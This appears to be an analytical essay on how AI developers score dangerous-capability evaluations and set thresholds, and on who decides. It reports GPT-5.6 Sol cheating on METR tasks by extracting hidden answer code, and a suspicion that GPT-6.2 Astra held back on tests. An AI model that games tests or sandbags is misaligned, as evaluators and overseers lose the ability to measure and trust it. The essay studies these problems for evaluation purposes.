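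Experts and models also need comparable tools. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of highly specialised knowledge, from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. The model had web search in the original run, but the models it was compared with did not.

"Better than experts" can mean better than the average expert or better than every expert tested. SecureBio made the stronger claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting that it outscored every human specialist on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Yet SecureBio's biologists, working with a version of the model without safeguards, found that it still needed human input because its judgment and perspective were limited. They also reported that it gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks with both peaceful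 and harmful uses. A model can outscore specialists and still need human input because the test questions are already framed, while a person working on a real project has to decide which questions to ask.

### When the model refuses to answer

A model with safety training may refuse to answer some questions in a dangerous capability test, and the evaluator then has to decide how to score those refusals.

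On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a test of biorisk knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific. Infobae reports that the model refused 9.4 per cent of the questions on that test. It scored 78.3 per cent if refusals didn't count as correct, and 85.0 per cent if they did. The indicative threshold for High capability was 80 per cent, so whether the model reached it depended on how refusals were marked.

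OpenAI uses the higher figure because it wants to estimate ability that safety training may hide. A model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may find a way to get the answer. Counting refusals as failures could also lead to circular reasoning. A model with strong safety training would score low, and the developer would conclude that it lacked the capability and therefore didn't need strong safeguards.

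Counting every refusal as correct is an extreme assumption, since the model would surely get some of those questions wrong. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra helps to show how many. The two models have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and OpenAI changed only what GPT-Rosalind-6 would answer and who could use it. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and scored 63.3 per cent before any adjustment. GPT-Rosalind-6's share of questions answered was about 20 percentage points higher and its score was 15 points higher, which suggests that it got roughly three-quarters of the extra questions right.

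This estimate is rough because the unadjusted scores use the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. That may also explain why the adjustment adds only 6.7 points although the model refused 9.4 per cent of the questions. The unadjusted score already counts a question as correct if the model refused it in a few attempts but usually answered it correctly.

GPT-Rosalind-6 needed only 1.7 of the 6.7 points that the adjustment added, about a quarter, to reach 80 per cent. The questions it still refused may be harder than the ones it began to answer, but they would have to be much harder to keep its real ability below the threshold. OpenAI's decision to treat the model as above 80 per cent therefore looks reasonable.

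SecureBio instead excludes refusals from the calculation. A model that answers 60 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and refuses 20 would score 60 per cent if refusals count as wrong, 80 per cent if they count as correct, and 75 per cent if the evaluator excludes them. An evaluator who excludes refusals in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. That assumption becomes riskier as refusals increase. In one assessment, SecureBio compared a new model with two others that had refused between 35 and 90 per cent of some test sets. When a model refuses 90 per cent of the questions, its score depends on the tenth it answered, and those may not be typical.

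The refusal rate can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between early October and early November 2026, most models on its refusal test stayed fairly steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the benign questions to 57 per cent. Anyone who compares unadjusted scores from different dates could mistake a change in willingness to answer for a change in knowledge.

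### When the model cheats

A model that cheats causes a similar difficulty, because the evaluator still doesn't know whether it could have done the task properly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

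METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model could have done. Marking cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have finished honestly, though cheating may simply have been easier. Marking it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts, though apparently neutral, left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The result then depended on extrapolation from the remaining tasks, which is why the interval was so wide.

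The choice of rule also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It also suspected that the wording of instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed all three. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems.

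Cheating attempts are worth keeping on record even when they earn no marks, because a model that can extract hidden answers from a test environment has demonstrated a skill that matters for cybersecurity. METR's standard rule is a sensible way to measure ordinary software work, but a tester interested in cyberattacks might consider some of those failures the most important results.

### Experts in place of a score

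OpenAI's pilot had no answer key. Two pandemic specialists probed GPT-6.2 Astra for dangerous ideas, and Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and does poorly at combining known concepts into new threats.

In the GPT-4 trial, experts wrote the rubrics in advance and applied them to each answer. In the pilot, the specialists chose the prompts, read the responses and decided what counted as impressive, so the result depended directly on their judgment. This approach suits the search for new threats because nobody can write an answer key for ideas that no one has had. The GPT-4 trial had tried to score innovation with a rubric, and almost everyone scored low. OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-4 had failed to help or whether participants had preferred well-known methods they expected to work.

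The published verdict doesn't make clear what the specialists compared the model with. They were simulating an adversary without specialised knowledge, but they judged the results with the knowledge of leading scientists. An idea that seems obvious to someone who has studied pandemics for decades could still be new and useful to a beginner. "Weakness" might therefore mean that the model offered nothing beyond what a beginner could find, or only that it offered nothing to surprise an expert.

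OpenAI published one overall verdict from the two specialists, so outsiders can't tell whether they disagreed. Outsiders also can't calculate an error rate, as they could for a grader who marked answers against a key. OpenAI could learn more about the specialists' reliability without publishing dangerous ideas. For example, it could have other experts separately assess the same responses, mixed with proposals written by people at known levels of training. If the experts couldn't tell a beginner's proposals from a specialist's, their low opinion of the model's ideas would mean much less.

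## Where do capability thresholds and pass marks come from?

A developer sets the capability threshold, which is stated in words, separately from the indicative threshold, which is a score. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, drew the same distinction for exams in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994). Examiners have a level of competence in mind, and the passing score is their attempt to locate it on a scale.

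A developer can choose a sensible capability threshold but a poor pass mark, or the reverse. The ability to help a novice make a weapon may be a sensible trigger for stronger safeguards even if a score of 80 per cent on a question set is a poor sign of that ability. Equally, a carefully chosen pass mark is little use if nobody can tell what the wording of the threshold means.

### The wording

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026, but the texts they quoted from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not the latest. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The table uses the wording of these two versions and of OpenAI's April 2025 text.

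| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons (lower level) | Cyberattacks (lower level) | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | None, since Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 | None stated at this level |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | The model removes bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations" by automating them | Tools available in 2021 for biology, none stated for cyber |
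| Google DeepMind | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

The biological thresholds look similar, and each depends on a word, such as "significantly" or "meaningful", that careful readers could apply differently. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. A fivefold increase sounds significant, but the beginner will still almost certainly fail. Neither word makes clear whether to consider the ratio or the difference. OpenAI does specify the baseline, but the blog ailabwatch still found OpenAI's biological threshold unclear and called its cyber threshold "pretty vague".

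Google DeepMind's phrase is ambiguous in a different way, because "severe" could describe either an attack or its expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. The model is over the threshold if "severe" describes the attack, but perhaps not if it describes the ten expected deaths. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added a lower level for attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe", so its assessors now have to judge whether the harm from each imagined attack would be severe or only significant.

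The companies don't share a scale of harm either. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense and has deliberately not adopted a legal definition. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold for casualties than OpenAI does. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

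A developer can also move a threshold by rewriting it. Anthropic revised its upper biological threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", after conceding that many models already met the old wording, read literally. Under the old text, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Under the new text, the model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, for a team with millions of dollars, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires less harm but seems to require much more help from the model, so a model that gave experts real but limited assistance could have crossed the old threshold and stay below the new one with the same test results.

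OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Because OpenAI's threshold requires "automating", ailabwatch worries that a model could help human attackers enormously and still not meet it.

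The lack of a cyber threshold made a practical difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced extra safeguards, including a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, and Anterola and colleagues argue that it met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but its policy had no cyber threshold that would have required them.

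### Reasons for the numbers

The purpose of an indicative threshold is easier to find out than the reason for its value. Google DeepMind calls its own "alert thresholds". They are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and the company can base them on test scores, expert opinion or other information. Its framework doesn't specify scores for them. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google DeepMind still considers it far from the critical level, the response may include moving the threshold. This is reasonable, because an alert that every new model triggers is useless. But someone has to judge whether the model is still far from the critical level, and they need more than the score that triggered the alert to do so.

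In Anthropic's uplift trials, experts tried to write protocols with and without a model, and the company decided beforehand to treat a doubling of the score as a warning sign. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97 times. Both would have crossed a threshold of 1.8. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2, or between 1.97 and 1.82, might be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues report no derivation of the threshold of 2. Doubling a protocol's score also does not double the chance that the protocol works. If a single missing step makes a protocol fail, one that improves from 30 to 60 marks out of 100 may be no more likely to succeed.

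In its current policy, Anthropic does not promise to name such numbers in advance. It says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Not setting numbers in advance avoids false precision, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a developer has failed to meet its own standard.

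OpenAI does not explain in its framework how it chose figures such as the 80 per cent threshold, which GPT-Rosalind-6 reached only when refusals counted as correct. The choice affected the result, because the model would have been above a threshold of 75 per cent and below one of 90 per cent however OpenAI treated refusals.

An expert baseline has the advantage of being measured, but GPT-4o scored about 30 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' 22 per cent. If OpenAI had used the expert score as its threshold, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the company rated below High, would have crossed it. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level performance on this test as a precondition for concern that leading models have already met, so meeting it no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

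### How much evidence is enough?

Choosing an indicative threshold means deciding how strong the evidence must be before a developer acts on it. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone can't settle this. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. That judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

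A simple rule connects the evidence to the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, $A$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A developer that treats the model as dangerous faces an average cost of $(1-p)A$. One that treats it as safe faces an average cost of $pM$. The first is smaller when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+M}$$

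If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability exceeds 1 per cent. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Two people who agree that the probability is 5 per cent will therefore reach opposite decisions if one accepts the first ratio and the other accepts the second.

The same rule affects what a low score can justify. Say that, before testing, experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 10 per cent. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90 per cent chance of scoring above the indicative threshold, and a safe one has a 20 per cent chance. After a high score, the probability of danger rises to about 33 per cent. After a low score it falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4 per cent. A developer that considers a miss nine times as costly can clear the model, but one that considers it 99 times as costly can't,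 because 1.4 per cent is still above its limit. For the second developer the test makes no difference, and it would need a more sensitive one before any score could change its decision. (These numbers are invented, and for real tests nobody knows them well.)

The rule also assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. If they prevent only half, the limit in the 99-to-1 case rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

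The threshold depends on whose losses the formula counts. The developer bears the delays and lost customers, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. If a miss harms society 99 times as much as a false alarm harms the developer, but the developer would bear only 4 of those 99 units of harm, a purely selfish developer would wait until the probability exceeded 20 per cent before acting, even if it read every test result honestly.

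Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One of his examples was polio vaccine, which a doctor might give to children or a vet to animals. Both could use the same probability that a batch is safe, even though no single verdict would suit both uses. On this view, AI evaluators would report, say, a 4 per cent chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and somebody else would weigh the consequences.

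Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 4 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 4 per cent is the right figure, and that hypothesis could also be wrong. Heather Douglas strengthened the objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at what scientists do before they calculate anything. She discussed a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers in 1978, and others re-examined them in 1980 and 1990 and got different tumour counts. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who counts these as tumours will raise more false alarms, while one who doesn't will miss more real tumours. A grader deciding whether a vague sentence counts as a required step in a protocol faces the same choice. If graders lean one way because they fear one error more than the other, that fear has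 already affected the score before anyone turns it into a probability.

Douglas's argument makes it doubtful that evaluators could produce a probability free of value judgments. Jeffrey's division of labour would still help, because readers could see whether a disagreement was about the model or about the harm each kind of error would do. At present they have to guess, since none of the three companies' thresholds includes a probability or a ratio of those harms.

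### Pass marks in exams

Examiners have worked on a similar problem for decades, because licensing boards must set the minimum score a person needs to practise as a nurse or a pilot. One of the most widely used methods comes from a 1971 textbook chapter by William Angoff, an American testing researcher. A panel of judges who know the profession first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, a person just competent enough to deserve to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every exam question, the probability that this candidate would answer it correctly. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the average of these totals across judges becomes the pass mark.

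Suppose an exam has four questions. One judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.4. A stricter judge's total is 2.8 and a more lenient judge's is 2.0. The average is 2.4 out of 4, so the pass mark is 60 per cent, although the judges' own marks run from 50 to 70 per cent. Later versions of the method add practice questions and a discussion, show the judges how real candidates performed, and then let them revise their estimates.

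In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), the education researcher Gene Glass reviewed the available methods for setting pass marks and concluded that each was either arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. Judges disagreed with one another, and different methods produced different pass marks for the same exam. He thought a precise procedure only hid the fact that somebody had picked a number. He recommended giving up absolute standards and asking whether performance had got better or worse.

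Several colleagues replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. James Popham argued that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or merely based on someone's judgment, as an arbitrator's decision is. He said pass marks are arbitrary in the second sense, but careful procedures can keep them from being capricious. James Block made a similar defence and added that schools can't do without standards. Michael Scriven conceded more, agreeing that existing methods were poor, but he thought examiners could anchor standards to what people need to be able to do.

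Popham's distinction seems right, and it suggests what to ask an AI developer that has chosen 80 per cent. Choosing the number will always involve judgment, but the developer can still show who chose it, what they knew, how much they disagreed and whether a second panel would choose something similar. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the number came from careful judgment or caprice.

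However, the Angoff method would be harder to use on AI models than on nurses. An experienced nurse has worked with many barely competent colleagues and can picture how one would answer a test question, but nobody has seen a model that is only just dangerous enough to help a novice cause mass casualties. A licensing board can also check later whether nurses who barely passed make more mistakes at work. There is no acceptable way to run a similar check for biological weapons, so a panel could agree closely on the wrong pass mark and never find out.

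When developers clear a model because it scores below an older one they judged safe, they are already following something like Glass's advice to stick to comparisons. This works until a new model is clearly more capable than the older one. Someone then has to decide how large an increase is too large.

### Starting from acceptable harm

Scriven wanted an anchor outside the test, and risk management has a similar idea. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose starting with the harm that society is willing to accept and working back to the capability. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a given amount. Researchers then build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to the harm. The capability threshold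 is the ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

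An invented example shows how the derivation would work and how much it depends on the number of groups attempting an attack. Suppose society will accept an increase of 1 in 1,000 in the yearly probability of a biological attack. Ten groups try each year, and without AI each succeeds with probability 1 in 100,000, so the yearly probability is about 1 in 10,000. The model could then raise each group's chance elevenfold before reaching the limit. If a hundred groups try, the yearly probability without AI is already about 1 in 1,000, and doubling each group's chance reaches the limit. An uplift threshold of 2 would therefore be right for a hundred groups but much too strict for ten, and no test of the model can measure how many groups there are.

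Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, and that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk its latest model poses. But estimates of risk from AI are very unreliable, and a company facing a limit has an incentive to produce low ones. Setting the limit also requires someone to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much safeguards may cost and choose how to treat uncertainty. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, with risk thresholds informing those thresholds but not dictating them. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level of risk.

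### The 2026 attempt at common limits

Anterola and colleagues tried the approach with numbers, in the hope of finding minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share. For each kind of attack they define expected yearly harm as

$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_{\text{success}}$ the chance that one succeeds and $h$ the harm if it does. They calculate this with and without AI for ten kinds of cyberattack and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor. It equals 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface, and less than 1 when the developer restricts access. It can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model.

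Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model about as capable as Mythos Preview would cause 67.9 billion dollars of additional harm a year. Their main external input is other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a range of 100 billion to a trillion. They supplied most of the other inputs themselves. They divided the 500 billion among the ten kinds of attack, and chose the figures for how many attacks AI would add and how often those would succeed. They also chose the exposure factors, without a source. They disclose all this, call the values illustrative and want expert panels and incident data to replace them.

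They put most weight on the conclusion that the added harm from public access to such a model exceeds a reference level of a billion dollars a year. This holds even if their estimates are far off. If cybercrime costs only 100 billion dollars a year, the added harm is still about 13.6 billion. About 73 per cent of the harm in their original estimate comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature, but even if defenders prevented all of that, 18.25 billion would remain.

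The conclusion is robust partly because the reference level is low. A billion dollars is 0.2 per cent of 500 billion, so anything that made cybercrime 0.2 per cent worse would reach it, and a popular piece of ordinary software might do that. The billion-dollar figure comes from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with a yearly total and treat the figure only as an order of magnitude. They calculate that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows to get below it. That percentage is one billion divided by the 67.9 billion total, so it depends on every guess behind that total.

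Under the cyber capability threshold they propose, a model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed the whole attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed beforehand. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. They chose it because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack, so they see the first completion as a real change. They prefer this to a success rate such as 5 per cent because a developer could always ask why it should be 5.

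They require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the method they name, any success puts the lower end above zero. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent, so one lucky run still triggers the threshold. Requiring a lower end above 5 per cent would fix the problem, and GPT-5.5's 2 completions in 10 would no longer be enough. But they would then have to defend that number, which they hoped to avoid. The rule can also miss a capable model, since one that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts.

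Anterola and colleagues give no number for biology. In cybersecurity, records of breaches and results from simulated networks can correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often the whole sequence succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Delphi panels could collect experts' estimates systematically but could not check them. Anterola and colleagues also found no biology test that covers the whole attack, still has room for scores to rise and has been validated across the field.

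They describe a possible biological limit. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine thousands of random draws from those estimates. The limit would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a figure fixed in advance, for which they suggest Anthropic's factor of 2. The model would also have to help at the stages that now hold attackers back.

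Choosing the 90th percentile means acting once there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the true uplift is above 2. That choice minimises expected loss if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thought a miss was 99 times as bad would use the 99th percentile. Anterola and colleagues don't discuss the choice in these terms, but anyone who adopts their limit is implicitly judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

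### Who should choose

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about who should make these choices and on what grounds. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the OECD, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Survey respondents disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies alone set thresholds (average score −1.43). They also tended to disagree with leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), but supported panels of different stakeholders (1.08). The likely reason is that they distrust the incentives involved. They agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54, the second-highest average in the survey) and that companies may play down risks (1.44).

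Respondents agreed less on how to set capability thresholds. Basing them on threat models scored 1.05, and basing them on human uplift studies scored 0.61. Deriving them from risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, scored only 0.54, and private-sector respondents were slightly against it on average. (Schuett is an author of both papers.) Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

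The survey is better evidence of what policy specialists wanted in 2024 than of what would work. Many invitees belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, and Schuett and colleagues note that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questions may have suggested that they are. Even these respondents agreed more strongly that thresholds should be justified (1.42) than with any of the four ways the survey offered to justify a risk threshold. The most popular of the four was expert opinion, at 0.63.

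## How does a set of results become one verdict?

The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave conflicting results. OpenAI's own tests showed little change, Sequitur's showed large improvements, and the two pandemic specialists were unimpressed. SecureBio found both gains and losses, as thezvi notes. OpenAI still had to give a single answer, and designated the model High for biological and chemical weapons.

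### Rules for combining results

A developer could treat a model as dangerous if it scores high on any one test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer runs five independent tests, each with a 90 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm on a safe one. A dangerous model would almost never get past all five, but a safe model would set off at least one alarm 41 per cent of the time. If the developer required all five scores to be high, false alarms would almost disappear, but it would catch a dangerous model only 59 per cent of the time. Requiring at least three high scores would bring both kinds of error below 1 per cent.

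In practice, a three-out-of-five rule would do much worse than that, because real tests aren't independent. A model that recognised tests and held back, as thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra did, might score low on all five. Five low scores would be barely more reassuring than one in that case.

Weighing the evidence instead of counting alarms has the same difficulty. In the earlier invented example, one high score raised the probability of danger from 10 to about 33 per cent. A second high score, on an independent test of the same quality, would raise it to about 69 per cent. But if the second test has mostly the same questions in different words, the probability should stay close to 33 per cent. Someone has to judge how much the two tests overlap, usually without enough data to calculate it.

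### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and controls the resources for testing. The board's safety committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of the board's members.

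Google DeepMind relied on committees in its February 2025 framework. When a model reached an alert threshold, staff would draw up a response plan, and bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve it.

In all three cases, people inside the company make the first decision. Outsiders may supply evidence or comments, but the company doesn't need their agreement. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR comparison of twelve published safety policies, which found some accountability mechanism in all twelve but capability thresholds in only nine. So three companies had said who was answerable for the decision without saying what level of capability would require a decision.

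### How much OpenAI's framework leaves open

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what OpenAI's framework obliges anyone to do. It uses affordance theory, which studies how a thing's design makes some actions easier and others harder. In the theory's terms, a speed bump "requests" that drivers slow down, while a locked gate "refuses" to let them through. The paper sorts the framework's provisions for the leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee in the same way, from those that merely allow an action to those that demand or refuse it.

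One analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests tests in three areas but does not require them. Those areas cover a small minority of the 24 kinds of AI risk in an MIT catalogue. The framework also allows the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or to decide without it. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than the rest of the text, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

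Coggins and colleagues are convincing about who holds the power, because OpenAI's own words support them. Their finding that the framework requires nothing is less informative. They argue that the framework is only a PDF and so can't force anyone to do anything, which would be equally true of the strictest policy. Law could give a policy force, and Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act increasingly require safety frameworks. Even then, the framework a regulator enforced would still let OpenAI's leadership overrule the group.

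Two of their other claims are weaker. They infer from OpenAI's removal of the "Medium" capability label that the company encourages the release of models at that level. "Allows" would be more accurate, since OpenAI's stated reason was that the label had played no practical role. They also write that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-leads the board's safety committee, relying on an announcement from May 2024. OpenAI reorganised the committee under an independent chair that September, and Altman left it.

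Leaders can also choose to be more cautious than any test requires. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would postpone the start of training its next generation of models from November to January. He called the delay of at least six weeks precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. A framework that tied every decision to a test score would not have required this delay or helped Amodei explain it.

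### A trigger or an argument

A developer can limit its own discretion by fixing a trigger before testing begins. It writes down which tests it will use, what score will count as the trigger and what it will do if a model reaches that score. Outsiders can then check whether it kept its commitment. However, the developer has to commit before it knows how well the tests work. If a test turns out to be faulty or too easy, the developer must either act on a bad result or break its own rule.

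Alternatively, the developer can write an overall argument afterwards, using whatever evidence it has, including things nobody planned to measure, to explain why the risk is acceptable. This approach handles surprises much better. In its August 2026 Risk Report, for instance, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which no pass mark would have reflected. But the people writing the argument already know the results and which conclusion would let them release the model.

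OpenAI's design is a mixture, since it fixes scores beforehand but lets a high score start a discussion, not end one.

### Anthropic's move from one to the other

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was close to an automatic trigger. It grouped models into AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. According to Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the promise covered both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching a threshold.

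In October 2024 Anthropic redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement that they exist in advance. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections and said it had ruled out the need for level 4. By then its policy contained general capability thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that Anthropic's website described the major changes. Obsolete replied that the main version history didn't mention this change, which appeared only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

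Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, completed the move by replacing decisive tests named in advance with a strong argument. Anthropic makes this argument in Risk Reports, such as the one from August 2026, and each new model's system card assesses what that model changes. The past two years support Anthropic's claim that it cannot yet name decisive tests, since models have repeatedly outgrown tests soon after developers chose them.

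Thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the resulting verdicts are "ultimately a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers data, sees the numbers go up a little, and then decides whether this amounts to a new level. He also worries about judging each model by how it differs from the last, because a series of small changes could stretch an argument further than anyone would have accepted from scratch. For example, ten successive improvements of 5 per cent compound to more than 60 per cent.

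Thezvi nevertheless thinks the process usually produces good decisions, so his complaint is about what outsiders can check. Anterola and colleagues have a similar concern about the whole industry, which is that if nobody can audit a threshold, a company can justify almost any release while claiming to keep commitments similar to its competitors'.

### Four readings of one threshold

One example of such arguments concerns CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could help people with basic training make a known weapon. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon, and in its current form it depends on whether a model can stand in for rare experts.

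In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many models met the old wording if it was read literally, but rejected that reading. Judges often do the same with a badly drafted law, asking what it was meant to prevent. Unlike a judge, though, Anthropic was interpreting a rule that bound Anthropic, and it already had the test results. The May 2026 rewording was an improvement because it put the narrower reading into the published text.

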